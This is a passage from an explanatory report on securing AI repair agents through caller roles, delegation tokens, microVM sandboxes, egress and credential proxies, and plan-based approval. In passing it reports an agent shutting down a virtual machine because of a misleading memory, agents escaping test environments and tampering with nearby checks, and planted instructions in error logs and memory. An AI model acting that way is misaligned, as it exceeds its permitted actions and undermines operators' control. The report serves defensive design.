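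Agents do act on misleading memories. Microsoft reports that its agent once shut down a virtual machine after a logging failure interrupted its safety checks, because the situation matched a past case in which shutting down had been safe. A low-privilege user could plant a similar memory, although that is not what happened here.

Microsoft's remedy is to build the agent's environment from the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. There are four roles:

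- Readers can observe the agent but not direct it.
- Users can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour.
- Operators can manage shared settings but not approve high-privilege actions.
- Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority to do so.

The caller's role determines which tools the agent has, what its sandbox can reach, which memory it can read or write, which credentials the system may supply and which actions need approval. If Tom has the User role, his session cannot save the health check advice where Maya's session would find it. Microsoft's rule allows the environment to narrow the caller's authority but forbids the agent from ever widening it.

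The remedy still leaves some openings. An operator who manages shared settings could influence an administrator's session, though fewer people can do so than before. Outsiders with no role at all can also get text into an administrator's session, for example by planting an instruction in an error log. Microsoft also reports that it had blocked an action through one tool but the agent could still take it through another, a gap it has since closed. Microsoft has not published measurements of how well the roles work.

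Choosing an agent's permissions is harder still in group conversations. If Tom and Maya both write in one chat thread, the safe choice is to give the agent only the permissions they share, but the agent then becomes less useful to Maya when Tom joins. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions, so each company has to devise its own rule.

### Vercel's two descriptions of its agent

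Vercel describes its agent's identity in two ways that seem to conflict. In its announcement, Vercel says that, unlike agents that act as their users, its agent is its own principal, does not inherit the user's access, and never has more access than the person directing it. But in its documentation, Vercel says that the agent "uses your existing Vercel permissions" and that Vercel attributes the agent's changes to the user "via Vercel Agent".

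Together, the two descriptions amount to delegation. The agent's actions are recorded under its own name, its permissions cannot exceed the user's, and an approved plan determines which of those permissions it may use to make a change. However, the claim that the agent does not inherit access is too strong for reads, since most reads need no plan.

The records are also less direct than the announcement suggests. According to Vercel, the team's activity log records when an agent session starts, when a plan requests extra permissions and when a user approves a plan in the dashboard. The session and approval entries include the user's name, but the permission request appears as a system event, so someone investigating a change may have to combine several entries. The documentation does not list individual reads as logged events, so the log may not show which secrets the agent saw.

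On GitHub, however, the agent uses the access of Vercel's GitHub app, not the user's own role in the repository. A user who can open a Vercel project but has no GitHub access to its private code could apparently ask the agent to read that code and propose changes to it. Microsoft warns about this kind of borrowed access. The exposure is limited because, apart from cloning public repositories, the agent can work only on repositories connected to a Vercel project that the user can access.

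GitHub's records also mix the two identities. Vercel's app creates each commit (a saved code change). If the user has connected a GitHub account, the agent tries to add them as a co-author and open the pull request in their name. A colleague may see a pull request from Maya that contains a commit from the app, and would miss that an agent did the work if they relied on the name at the top.

### When one agent delegates to another

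Agents increasingly delegate parts of their work to sub-agents. A repair agent might ask one to search the logs and another to prepare a release. An agent should give a sub-agent no more authority than it has itself, and preferably only what the sub-agent's task needs. If Maya lets the repair agent read orders and restart servers, the agent can let a sub-agent read orders but not issue refunds.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates a sub-agent's authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions held at every step of the delegation chain, so adding an agent can never add authority. In tests of Tallam's policy program, this rule held in every trial and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam did not test it with a live agent, and getting every service to receive and trust an accurate record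 of the chain is harder than the calculation.

As Tallam explains, most existing systems lose part of the chain because they typically judge a request by its most recent caller. Suppose Tom, who isn't allowed to release software, asks the repair agent for help, and it passes the job to a release agent that is allowed to. A deployment service that checks only the release agent's permissions will allow the release.

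Token exchange solves some of this. A token can nest one `act` field inside another, so it can name Tom, the release agent, and the repair agent that called the release agent. But under the specification, the receiving service should base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. The service can still take account of Tom, but if the company had restricted the repair agent to reading, the service would not apply that restriction. The authorization server has to preserve it by reducing the token's scope at each exchange.

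Asking a central server at each step adds delay. South describes an alternative in which a token's holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer, and nobody can remove those restrictions. The token formats Macaroons and Biscuits both work this way. Such tokens suit agents that start many short-lived helpers, but they are hard to revoke because the issuer may not know how many restricted copies exist.

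### The state of the standards

No standards body has agreed on a format for the whole chain. The IETF has the most work under way. Its OAuth group's charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), was approved in June and lists new mechanisms for agents that act on behalf of users, including across organisations. At a meeting that month, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), group member George Fletcher counted 32 proposals about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. He argued that `sub` and `act` are not capable enough to represent agents. Bjorn Hjelm complained that he was seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem.

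Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that services lack common rules for extending a chain of actors and checking that it is genuine. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offers six alternative sets of rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, so neither has the standing of RFC 8693.

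Another IETF group, which works on workload identity, has gone further by adopting *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as the basis for its own draft. The paper, whose authors include staff from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. That makes its advice usable sooner, but the limits of those standards still apply. At a June meeting recorded by the IETF (2026), one supporter said the text felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked for more clarity on how the workload and OAuth parts fit together.

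In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, the centre was still planning its project to demonstrate agent identity in practice. The OpenID Foundation's white paper recommends delegation over impersonation but lists chains of agents among the unsolved problems. The foundation's AuthZEN specification lets services check requests against a central policy system. That could help a company enforce the cap, but it doesn't settle how to represent a chain of agents.

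A company that runs all its agents and services itself can use SPIFFE and token exchange now and set its own rules for narrowing scopes. The missing standards matter more when one company's agent calls another's, because the second company needs to understand and verify the first one's delegation chain.

### What separate identities cost

Organizations must register, review and eventually remove each new identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. Agents will add to that number, and NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal may find and use abandoned credentials. Removing an agent therefore means deleting its account and permissions everywhere, as well as cancelling its current token.

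Revocation can also be slow, because token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old ones. If Maya's employer revokes her original token five minutes after the agent obtains an hour-long token, the agent may keep working for another 55 minutes. That is ample time to do damage, since Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident. A 60-second token cuts the delay to a minute at most, but an hour's investigation then needs at least 60 tokens, and the agent loses access within a minute if the authorization server fails during an outage.

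The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can ease this trade-off by letting an identity provider notify other services of a revocation almost immediately, though only if those services support it. South also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, so that an agent with permission for three restarts cannot make a fourth, however quickly it works.

Companies also have to decide how much each identity should cover. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A single identity for each agent is easy to review and gives a continuous history, but revoking it stops every copy. A separate identity for each running copy lets a team stop a faulty copy while the rest continue, though there may be thousands of identities. A new identity for each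 task limits permissions most tightly, but makes it harder to notice that the same agent keeps making the same mistake.

These choices can be combined. The repair agent can keep a permanent name, each running copy can have its own workload identity, and each task can have its own short-lived token. If rows start disappearing from the orders table, the company can stop the copy responsible, revoke that task's token and search the agent's history for earlier deletions, while the other copies keep running.

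## Where should the agent's code run, and why discard the environment afterwards?

An agent that repairs software has to run code that nobody has reviewed, including its own patch and any packages the project's tests install. If that code runs on a production server, or on the same machine as the harness, a mistake can affect everything that machine can reach. How much a sandbox limits the damage depends on what it shares with its host and where its network traffic can go.

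### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Programs open files, start other programs and send network traffic by making system calls, which are requests to an operating-system kernel. The main types of sandbox differ in which kernel handles those requests.

| Sandbox | What handles the code's system calls | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host kernel's restrictions on the container |
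| gVisor | A separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel | gVisor, then the host's restrictions on gVisor |
| MicroVM | A full Linux kernel inside the virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor or the host's virtualisation code |

Containers give the weakest protection because they share the machine's kernel, and a bug in it can expose them all. An administrator can block the system calls that attackers are most likely to exploit, but ordinary software needs many of them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from AWS, cites a count of 224 different system calls needed by a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, while a trivial program needs 15.

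Google's gVisor is called a user-space kernel because it runs with an ordinary program's privileges. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it needs no hardware support for virtualisation, so a company can use it inside a rented virtual machine that cannot run microVMs. However, gVisor's developers acknowledge that some applications don't work in it and that every system call has more overhead.

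A microVM can run almost any Linux software because it has its own kernel, which can offer every feature without exposing the host's kernel. Security then depends mainly on the virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies the virtual machine's disk and network devices. AWS's monitor, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in the general-purpose QEMU, so an attacker has much less to exploit. *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial agent sandboxes that use Firecracker.

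Traditional virtual machines take seconds to start, which once made containers the obvious choice for short jobs. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds. Its memory overhead is about 3 MB per virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. AWS took these measurements of its own software under favourable conditions. Adding a network interface increased the startup time by about 20 milliseconds, and using Ubuntu's standard kernel increased it by 900.

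gVisor's developers say that it starts in milliseconds too. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, its memory overhead is small and mostly fixed, and most of the start-up delay in its tests came from Docker, the software that launched the containers. Work inside the sandbox can be slower, however. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. The paper considers this negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for its model, but a software build may read thousands of files between two responses, and *Sandlock* (2026) warns that build tools in particular can run into compatibility and performance problems.

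A production repair agent may work for many minutes and run packages written by strangers, so a microVM's stronger boundary justifies its start-up time. Start-up time matters more for a single Python script that takes 50 milliseconds. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs both require too much set-up for such a job, and proposes restricting an ordinary process instead.

### One sandbox from creation to deletion

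*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system built on Firecracker. For example, the shop's repair agent could use it to fix a failing test in the code that adds up orders.

1. The host copies the project onto a read-only disk. It leaves out the version history and anything that looks like a credential file, such as `.env` or `*.key`. A second, empty disk will hold whatever the agent changes.
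2. The operator lists the sites the job may contact, here only the Python package index. The microVM has no network card, so every connection has to pass through a proxy on the host. If the agent asks for an unlisted site, the proxy waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
3. The microVM starts, and the agent installs packages, edits the code and runs the tests. It can do this without asking permission for each command inside.
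4. When the job stops, the network closes. The system turns the project changes on the second disk into a patch, a line-by-line record of what is different.
5. The operator reviews the patch and applies it to the real project. The system checks every file against a policy before writing any of them. It refuses changes to sensitive files, such as the deployment pipeline's instructions, unless the operator has explicitly allowed them.
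6. The operator deletes the microVM, and everything the agent did not export disappears with it.

The fifth step needs the most care because the patch is meant to leave the sandbox. The policy can catch a suspicious change to the pipeline, but catching a subtle error in the order totals takes a reviewer who understands the code.

Ghosh's main automated test took 28.5 seconds, which covered downloading the system image, starting the microVM, installing a package and several deliberate waits. All 13 checks passed, including those confirming that the microVM had no network card and that credential files stayed out of it. The test used scripted attacks, and Ghosh has not yet tried the system against a capable agent told to escape.

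### What deletion removes and what survives

Deleting the sandbox removes any program that a malicious package planted there, even if nobody noticed it. It also removes any passwords that tests wrote to temporary files. The next job starts from a known image, so a repair can't succeed just because an earlier job left the right library behind.

This gradual divergence, called drift, also affects ordinary servers. Agache and colleagues write that AWS replaces whole server images instead of patching machines in place, because a decade of experience had shown how hard it is to keep software consistent across a large fleet. Even the same package manager can produce different results on different machines. AWS also recycles each slot that runs customers' code in its Lambda service within 12 hours. Docker's *How to Secure AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends destroying and recreating an agent's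 environment rather than trying to clean it.

A clean start gives less protection when material carries over from earlier work. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, starts a new process for each tool call and ends it afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Security overview*. But files persist between calls in the same conversation, according to a separate Microsoft page for the same product, titled *Security Overview*. A planted script could therefore still be there for the next call, even though a planted background program would have stopped when its call ended.

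The agent's memory lasts even longer, because Microsoft keeps memory files and summaries of past investigations across sessions. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session. Deleting the sandbox does not remove the entry, so McKerchar advises teams to log each write to memory as a security event.

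Caches can also carry harmful material between jobs. A shared store of downloaded packages saves time, but if one job can write to it, the next may install what that job left. Ghosh's system reuses a cached image but mounts it read-only. gVisor can save an idle sandbox and resume it later, which avoids another start-up but also restores any planted files. Deleting a sandbox cannot recall data that has already left it or undo changes the agent made through a tool outside it.

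### Closing the network

Code that can reach the internet can leak data without escaping its microVM. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel controls egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox.

Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't change it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the destination's name from the unencrypted opening message and compares it with a list. It passes permitted traffic through without decrypting it. The rules can change while the sandbox runs, so a job can download its packages, lose access to the package registry before it runs any generated code, and finish with no network access.

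A list of permitted sites has to cover every way out of the sandbox. Tuttle warns about sandboxes that block ordinary connections but still allow domain name lookups, which can carry data out. Another mistake is a firewall that treats an empty list as permission to connect anywhere. A permitted site can also give the agent an indirect route to other sites. For example, Ghosh notes that the standard download service for packages in the Go programming language fetches from other sites on request.

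Microsoft's *Control egress* shows how to allow or deny requests by host, path and method, so a rule can permit reads from an address but block uploads to it. These rules enforce denials only when inspection is set to "Full". If it is set to "None", traffic bypasses the policy. Microsoft therefore recommends trying both a permitted and a forbidden site from inside the sandbox before relying on the rules.

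### Microsoft's separation of harness and execution

Microsoft first ran Azure SRE Agent's harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine, a layout inherited from coding assistants. It separated them after several failures, because an agent may be able to tamper with checks that run beside it (Mehta, 2026, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*).

In the new design, the model's reasoning loop and the harness run in a trusted environment. The agent's tools and code run in a separate microVM and exchange structured requests with the harness. Inside the microVM, the agent can inspect files and start programs freely, but it cannot access the files that control its tools, policy or credentials. A proxy outside the microVM handles its network traffic and, according to Microsoft, denies every destination the policy does not allow.

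Microsoft's *Network Controls*, the product's guide to network settings, lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode, which lets the agent reach any internet address. The guide recommends that mode only for short-term development and testing without sensitive data, so customers should check which mode their own installation uses. A stricter mode sends the agent's traffic through the customer's private network, but traffic from connectors still goes over the public internet, where the customer's firewall can't inspect it.

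### Using a credential without holding it

A list of permitted sites does not protect credentials well, because a thief may use them on a site the agent needs. If an agent pushes code to GitHub, the list must include GitHub, so malicious code that steals the agent's GitHub token can use it there.

Microsoft's answer is to keep the real credential out of the microVM. When the agent runs `git push`, the `git` program asks for a credential as usual but receives a handle, a string that is meaningless to GitHub. The request then goes to the proxy, which checks the handle, replaces it with a short-lived credential and forwards the request. Each handle has four limits:

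- It works only during the tool call that asked for it, so another program can't save it for later in the session.
- It works for one destination. A handle for one repository is useless for another, even on the same site.
- It covers one operation. Permission to push a branch does not include permission to change the repository's settings.
- It works once, so sending the same request again does not produce another credential.

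Other companies use similar methods. Vercel's firewall adds credentials outside the microVM and can restrict them by path and method. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, gives the sandbox a placeholder and ties the real secret to named hosts. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced comparable features in April. Microsoft's one-use handle is stricter than a destination limit alone, which stops code from taking the secret elsewhere but may still let it make many requests to the permitted service.

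*Security overview* does not make entirely clear how strictly Microsoft applies this design. It says the identity service issues a short-lived token "to the tool process", but also that tool code never handles tokens directly. If the process held a real token, malicious code running in it could copy the token. The page may describe an older version, and Microsoft has not published an independent test of either version.

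A proxy also becomes a valuable target. Ghosh found nine flaws in Tracekit Box by feeding it malformed input, all now fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the log recorded the correct site.

Even a perfect credential proxy does not hide secrets that arrive as data, such as a password in a log. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets before they reach the model, but so far only inside the company.

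### Testing a repair on a copy

A sandbox lets an agent try a repair without touching live data. If the agent suspects that a rounding error is making order totals wrong, it can change the code, run the tests on invented orders and throw the results away. A wrong guess wastes some computing time but doesn't affect what customers are charged.

Vercel's agent works on a copy of the project. It runs the project's build, tests and linters (programs that check code for common mistakes) and shows the user only changes that pass. Passing tests rule out only the faults they check for, so Vercel's conclusion that the agent "still can't put anything broken in front of you" is too strong.

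The sandbox's copy of production lacks real traffic, so a fault that occurs only when two customers buy the last item at the same moment may not appear there. Its data may be stale, or masked to replace personal details with invented ones. If an apostrophe in a customer's surname caused the failure, masking may remove the surname that would have revealed it. Settings also differ, sometimes because of the sandbox's protections. For example, leaving out the `.env` file keeps passwords away from the agent, but that file may also contain the mistyped setting that broke the release.

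AWS ran into such differences when it moved Lambda customers from containers to Firecracker. One processor setting changed the timing of some programs and exposed minor bugs in two software libraries. Later, some customers reported slow domain name lookups. AWS moved them back to the old system and then found that a configuration error had stopped the microVMs from caching lookups. These problems appeared even though AWS had first tried the change on its own workloads, which is a good reason to release even a well-tested repair gradually and be able to reverse it quickly.

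Speed tests in a sandbox can make code look slower or faster than it would be in production. In the 2020 measurements, Firecracker completed around 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. It also did not force written data onto the disk, so some writes looked faster than they would if the data had to survive a crash. AWS expected to fix both problems, but an agent comparing two database queries still needs to account for how its sandbox differs from production.

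A database branch can make the data more realistic. It is a writable copy that starts from a snapshot and stores only changes separately, so it can be quick to create even for a large database. Suppose the agent is testing a change that requires a delivery address for every order. On a branch, it may find 300 old orders without one, which invented data would probably not reveal. But the branch can't show how long customers would wait if the same change locked the live table, and it becomes out of date as new orders arrive. An unmasked branch also contains real personal data, so the sandbox needs strict egress rules.

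A preview, a temporary copy of the changed website at its own address, helps the team find faults that ordinary tests miss, such as a payment button that doesn't respond in a browser. It normally receives no customer traffic and may use different settings from the live site. The team also has to check which database it uses, because if the preview is connected to the live database, a test order will be recorded as a real one.

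### What a sandbox cannot contain

Isolation does not stop an agent from misusing the tools it has been given. If the harness gives an agent a tool for restarting servers, the agent can restart the wrong one without leaving its sandbox. Similarly, isolation would not stop the agent in Goel's example, which can start a deployment pipeline, from misusing that ability.

Ghosh's example workflow reduces the pipeline risk by splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent writes its patch in a sandbox. The second runs the patched code without any secrets. The third can write to the repository but runs none of the project's code. A malicious patch can still get past the reviewer, but it can't use the repository's write token while the tests run.

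Isolation can also fail. AI agents broke out of test environments in July 2026. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) cite recent incidents to argue in *Airlock* that existing isolation mechanisms are not sufficient. Their design puts the agent and the program supervising it in separate virtual machines, which the processor's hardware protects from each other and from the host. An agent that took over its entire virtual machine would still be subject to the supervisor's network rules and could not alter the supervisor's logs.

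The extra protection slows some work. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, data moved between the two virtual machines 51% to 70% more slowly than in an ordinary arrangement within one machine. File performance fell by less than 15%. The slowdown might barely affect a repair agent that mostly exchanges short messages, but it would noticeably delay one copying large backups. Abdollahi and colleagues also say their design cannot prevent misuse of permitted outside services.

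### Set-up time, idle memory and blocked dependencies

For most repairs, starting the microVM is a minor part of the delay. Downloading an image and installing the project's packages can take much longer, so teams often prepare images in advance. They then have to keep those images up to date, or the agent will test its repair against old software.

A microVM also holds memory while the agent waits for its model to respond. With many agents, this idle memory can exceed the 3 MB overhead of each virtual machine monitor. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that reclaims memory from waiting microVMs and uses it to run more tools at once. gVisor returns unused memory to the host as an ordinary container does, which is one reason to choose it for running thousands of light tasks.

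The most frustrating drawback of a sandbox is often a blocked dependency. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent's sandbox includes more than 700 Python packages but does not allow arbitrary installation. Administrators can add packages in advance or open access to selected registries. If the network blocks a log server, the agent continues with its other sources and reports that the investigation is incomplete, but the missing log may explain the outage.

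McKerchar warns that a strict allowlist takes more work with every new integration, and that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. He suggests recording traffic to learn what is normal before blocking anything. A short allowlist is more practical for an agent that repairs one company's software than for one that researches the whole web, because its needs are more predictable. Microsoft advises customers to test their network settings with a representative incident, which lets a team find out before an outage that a log server is missing from the list.

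## How does an approved plan become a permission?

A read-only agent cannot apply a repair to the live system, even after the repair passes its tests in a sandbox. Under plan-based permission, a person approves the agent's plan, and the platform then has to turn that plan into a permission that a program can enforce.

### One rollback, from plan to permission

In Vercel's example of the checkout page that breaks at 11 pm, suppose the faulty version is release 42 and the last working one is release 41. The agent's plan for the rollback might look like this:

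```
Task:       Return the checkout page to the last working release
Target:     project "shop", currently on release 42
Operation:  roll back production to release 41
Scope:      read and write deployments in project "shop"
Risk:       medium; customers lose the other changes in release 42
Expiry:     15 minutes after approval
```

If Maya, the engineer on call, approves the plan at 11:05 pm, the platform could create this permission:

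```json
{
  "agent": "vercel-agent",
  "approved_by": "maya@shop.example",
  "action": "rollback",
  "project": "shop",
  "current_release": 42,
  "target_release": 41,
  "max_uses": 1,
  "expires": "23:20"
}
```

The layout of both is illustrative, but Vercel does limit each approval to the targets, operations, scopes and risk listed in the plan. Maya needs the plan in plain words so she can judge it. A program can't check a call against "return the checkout page to the last working release", but it can check that the project is `shop` and the release is 41.

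According to Vercel's documentation and announcement, the procedure has six steps.

1. The agent reads the logs and the list of deployments, which needs no approval, and traces the errors to release 42.
2. It proposes a plan that lists its tasks and the scopes each one requires.
3. It pauses until someone decides. Vercel's *Slack*, a guide to using the agent in the chat service of that name, adds that an unanswered request expires and the agent then cancels the plan.
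4. Maya approves or cancels the plan. She can decide only once.
5. The agent receives a short-lived permission and performs the rollback.
6. When the plan is complete, or if someone cancels it, the permission expires and the agent returns to read-only access.

Who may approve a plan depends on where the conversation takes place. According to Vercel's *Dashboard*, the guide to the agent's web interface, only the person who started the session can approve a plan there. In Slack, another member of the team can approve it, and the work then runs with the approver's access. Tom, a trainee who isn't allowed to roll back the shop, could therefore ask for a rollback in a Slack thread and Maya could approve it. Maya's permissions, not Tom's, would then limit the agent, which complicates Vercel's claim that the agent never has more access than the person directing it. The arrangement is still sensible,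 since Tom can't approve the plan with permissions he lacks. But Maya has to judge a plan shaped partly by messages from Tom and anyone else in the thread.

### Three checks on every call

In Vercel's design, an approved plan becomes a temporary permission, which Vercel calls a capability. The company says every call must be allowed by that capability, the scope of the agent's token and the team's existing permissions. It gives no worked examples, so the calls below are illustrations.

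| Call | Plan's capability | Token's scope | Team's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back `shop` to release 41 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Roll back `shop` to release 38 | Fail: the plan names release 41 | Pass | Pass |
| Roll back `shop-api` under a plan that covers both projects | Pass | Fail: the token covers only `shop` | Pass |
| Roll back `shop` to release 41 after Maya has lost the right to change deployments | Pass | Pass | Fail |

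Only the first call runs. A token alone would not be enough to block the second. Vercel's *Scopes and Permissions*, which covers tokens for outside applications, lists a single "Deployments" permission that allows either reading alone or reading and writing. Write access covers deployments in general, so such a token would not distinguish release 38 from release 41. The plan's capability can distinguish them because a rollback call has to identify one project and one deployment to return to, as Vercel's *Point production traffic to a previous production deployment by ID* shows.

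The third call resembles a case in Vercel's *Project scoped tokens*, where the service denies a token's requests to any project outside the token's scope. The fourth call shows why the platform should check the team's permissions at every call. If it checked them only when Maya approved the plan, it would not detect the change if an administrator removed her access a minute later.

Vercel runs these checks in its platform, outside the model. If the agent follows an instruction planted in an error log and tries release 38, which may contain an old security flaw, the call still fails.

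### GitHub changes need no plan

Vercel requires a plan for changes to its own resources, but the agent can create, update or close pull requests on GitHub without one. Vercel's *GitHub Operations* says an update can replace all the existing commits on a pull request's branch with a single commit. In its announcement of the Slack version, Vercel says instead that anything that changes code goes through an approved plan. The documentation is the better guide because it is more specific and repeats the exception on several pages.

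In the checkout case, the agent can therefore roll back the shop with Maya's approval and then open a pull request with a proper fix without her approving a second plan. This is arguably reasonable because the code normally reaches customers only after someone merges it. But opening a pull request can start a project's automated tests, which may have credentials the agent lacks, as in Goel's pipeline example. Closing a colleague's pull request or replacing its commits could also disrupt their work. A company that wants to require approval for these actions would have to enforce it on GitHub.

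### From Terraform to detailed authorization requests

Engineers separated plans from their execution long before AI agents existed. Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud servers to match a written description. Its `plan` command works out the necessary changes and can save them to a file. In one HashiCorp example, the plan adds four resources and changes or destroys none. An engineer can review the file and then run `apply` to perform "exactly these actions".

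Even this plan leaves some details open, such as a new server's identifier, which appears as "known after apply" because the cloud provider hasn't assigned it yet. But Terraform carries out the saved file, while an AI agent chooses its calls after approval and may choose differently from what it proposed. A Terraform plan also doesn't restrict credentials. Terraform usually holds cloud credentials that allow much more than any one plan requires, and the engineer trusts it to do only what the file lists. An agent is not predictable enough for that, so something outside the agent has to enforce the plan.

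The OAuth standard offers a way to write down such a restriction. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, explains that ordinary OAuth scopes can request read access to a profile but cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. It adds a field called `authorization_details`, which contains a list of structured requests. Each has a `type` and may include the permitted `actions`, the `locations` where they apply and the `identifier` of a specific resource. For the rollback, the action would be `rollback` and the identifier could be release 41.

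The format still leaves room for mistakes, because one entry grants every combination of the values in it. Suppose an agent needs to roll back to release 41 and delete release 42. A single entry listing both actions and both releases' locations would also let it delete release 41. The request needs two entries, one for each action and its location.

Deciding whether a new request exceeds an approved one is also difficult. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard comparison because fields mean different things in different services, so each service has to define its own. For example, one service may treat permission to write as including permission to read, while another may not.

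HashiCorp now uses these requests to restrict agents in Vault, its system for storing passwords and other secrets. After a public preview in June, HashiCorp made the feature generally available in Vault Enterprise 2.1. By default, Vault rejects an agent's request if its token has no `authorization_details`. When the agent acts for a user, Vault allows only what three sets of permissions have in common: the user's, the agent's maximum and those in the token. A short example from HashiCorp limits a token to reading one secret:

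```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "action": "read",
    "path_constraint": "secrets/my-secret",
    "type": "vault:path_access"
  }
]
```

HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault* applies this to Danielle, a developer who can read both production secrets and the access tokens for her team's code repositories. Her code-review agent's maximum permissions let it read the repository tokens but not production secrets, and the details in the agent's own token narrow this to one repository token for one session. If administrators make these details optional and the agent's token omits them, the agent can read everything that both Danielle's permissions and its own maximum permissions allow, including the other repository tokens.

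A detailed request does not show that a person has approved it. In the tutorial, the code that issues the agent's token copies the requested details into it without comparing them with a plan. A company that wants plan-based permission has to add that comparison. The developer embesozzi describes a design that ties the token to an approved plan. In one example, an agent proposes five operations to replace two production keys and update the stored copies. The user approves with a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, and the approval produces a signed token that lists those operations. The system then compares every action with the token and can ask for a second approval before an especially sensitive one. The post reports no tests of the design.

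### How restrictions get lost in translation

Vault can ensure that Danielle's agent reads only one repository token, but GitHub decides what the agent can do with that token. If the token allows writing, an agent that was supposed to only read and comment on code could also change it, even though both systems were enforcing their own rules correctly.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a simpler example. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The structured policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential with general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and allows the agent to send anything to anyone, including the summary to Bob. Checking the credential more carefully would not help, because it does not contain the restrictions.

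Zhou and Zhang express the condition for avoiding this as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that a company builds from it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as operation, recipient and content. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The symbol ⊆ means that every effect on the left must also be on the right.

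In the email example, sending the summary to Bob is on the left but not on the right, so the condition fails even if the agent never does it. Because the condition concerns what the agent could do, a test in which the agent behaves well cannot establish that the condition holds. A system that blocks some approved actions still satisfies the condition, though the agent becomes less useful.

For the rollback, a token that can change any deployment in `shop` would not meet the condition by itself. The plan's capability adds the missing restriction by limiting the change to release 41, provided that every route to production passes through the check. Zhou and Zhang write that a computer can verify the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a simple enough formal language, the translation includes every possible effect, and no route avoids the checks. These requirements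 are hard to meet in a production system with many outside services.

Describing a plan's effects is difficult even for a familiar tool. Vercel's *Performing an Instant Rollback on a Deployment* explains that a rollback also restores the earlier release's scheduled jobs and stops new releases from going live automatically. If Maya later merges the agent's fix, customers will not receive it until someone promotes a deployment, and the agent needs another approved plan to do that. Maya will not learn about these effects from a plan that mentions only the return to release 41.

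Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each tool may read, send and change, so that a program can compare the list with the approved policy. A contract that omits an effect could let a forbidden action through, while one that lists effects the tool cannot have could block legitimate work. Companies would also need to update the contracts whenever a tool changes. For example, a reporting tool might start sending its data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same.

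### When the system changes after approval

Suppose that a minute after Maya approves the rollback, another engineer publishes release 43, which fixes the checkout page. The agent's call still names the correct project and release 41, so it passes all three of Vercel's checks. The rollback then replaces a working release with an older one.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents, recommends tying an approval to the exact state that the approver reviewed. The system computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the plan changes. It stores this with the approver's name, a 15-minute expiry and a random number that works only once. Immediately before acting, it checks all of these and confirms that the conditions behind the decision still hold. Here, one condition would be that release 42 is still live, which is why the sample permission includes `current_release`.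 If release 43 has replaced it, the system stops and prepares a new plan.

Terraform has a similar safeguard. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform increases a serial number each time it saves a new record of the infrastructure. A saved plan includes the serial number from when it was made, and `apply` rejects the plan if the latest number is different. Because this check compares Terraform's own records, it may miss a change that someone made by hand and Terraform has not yet recorded.

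Vercel documents a check of this kind for one GitHub operation. The agent's attempt to replace the commits on a pull request fails if the branch has changed since the agent last examined it. Vercel describes no equivalent for production plans. Its rollback service refuses a new rollback while another rollback or promotion is in progress, but that would not protect release 43 once it was live.

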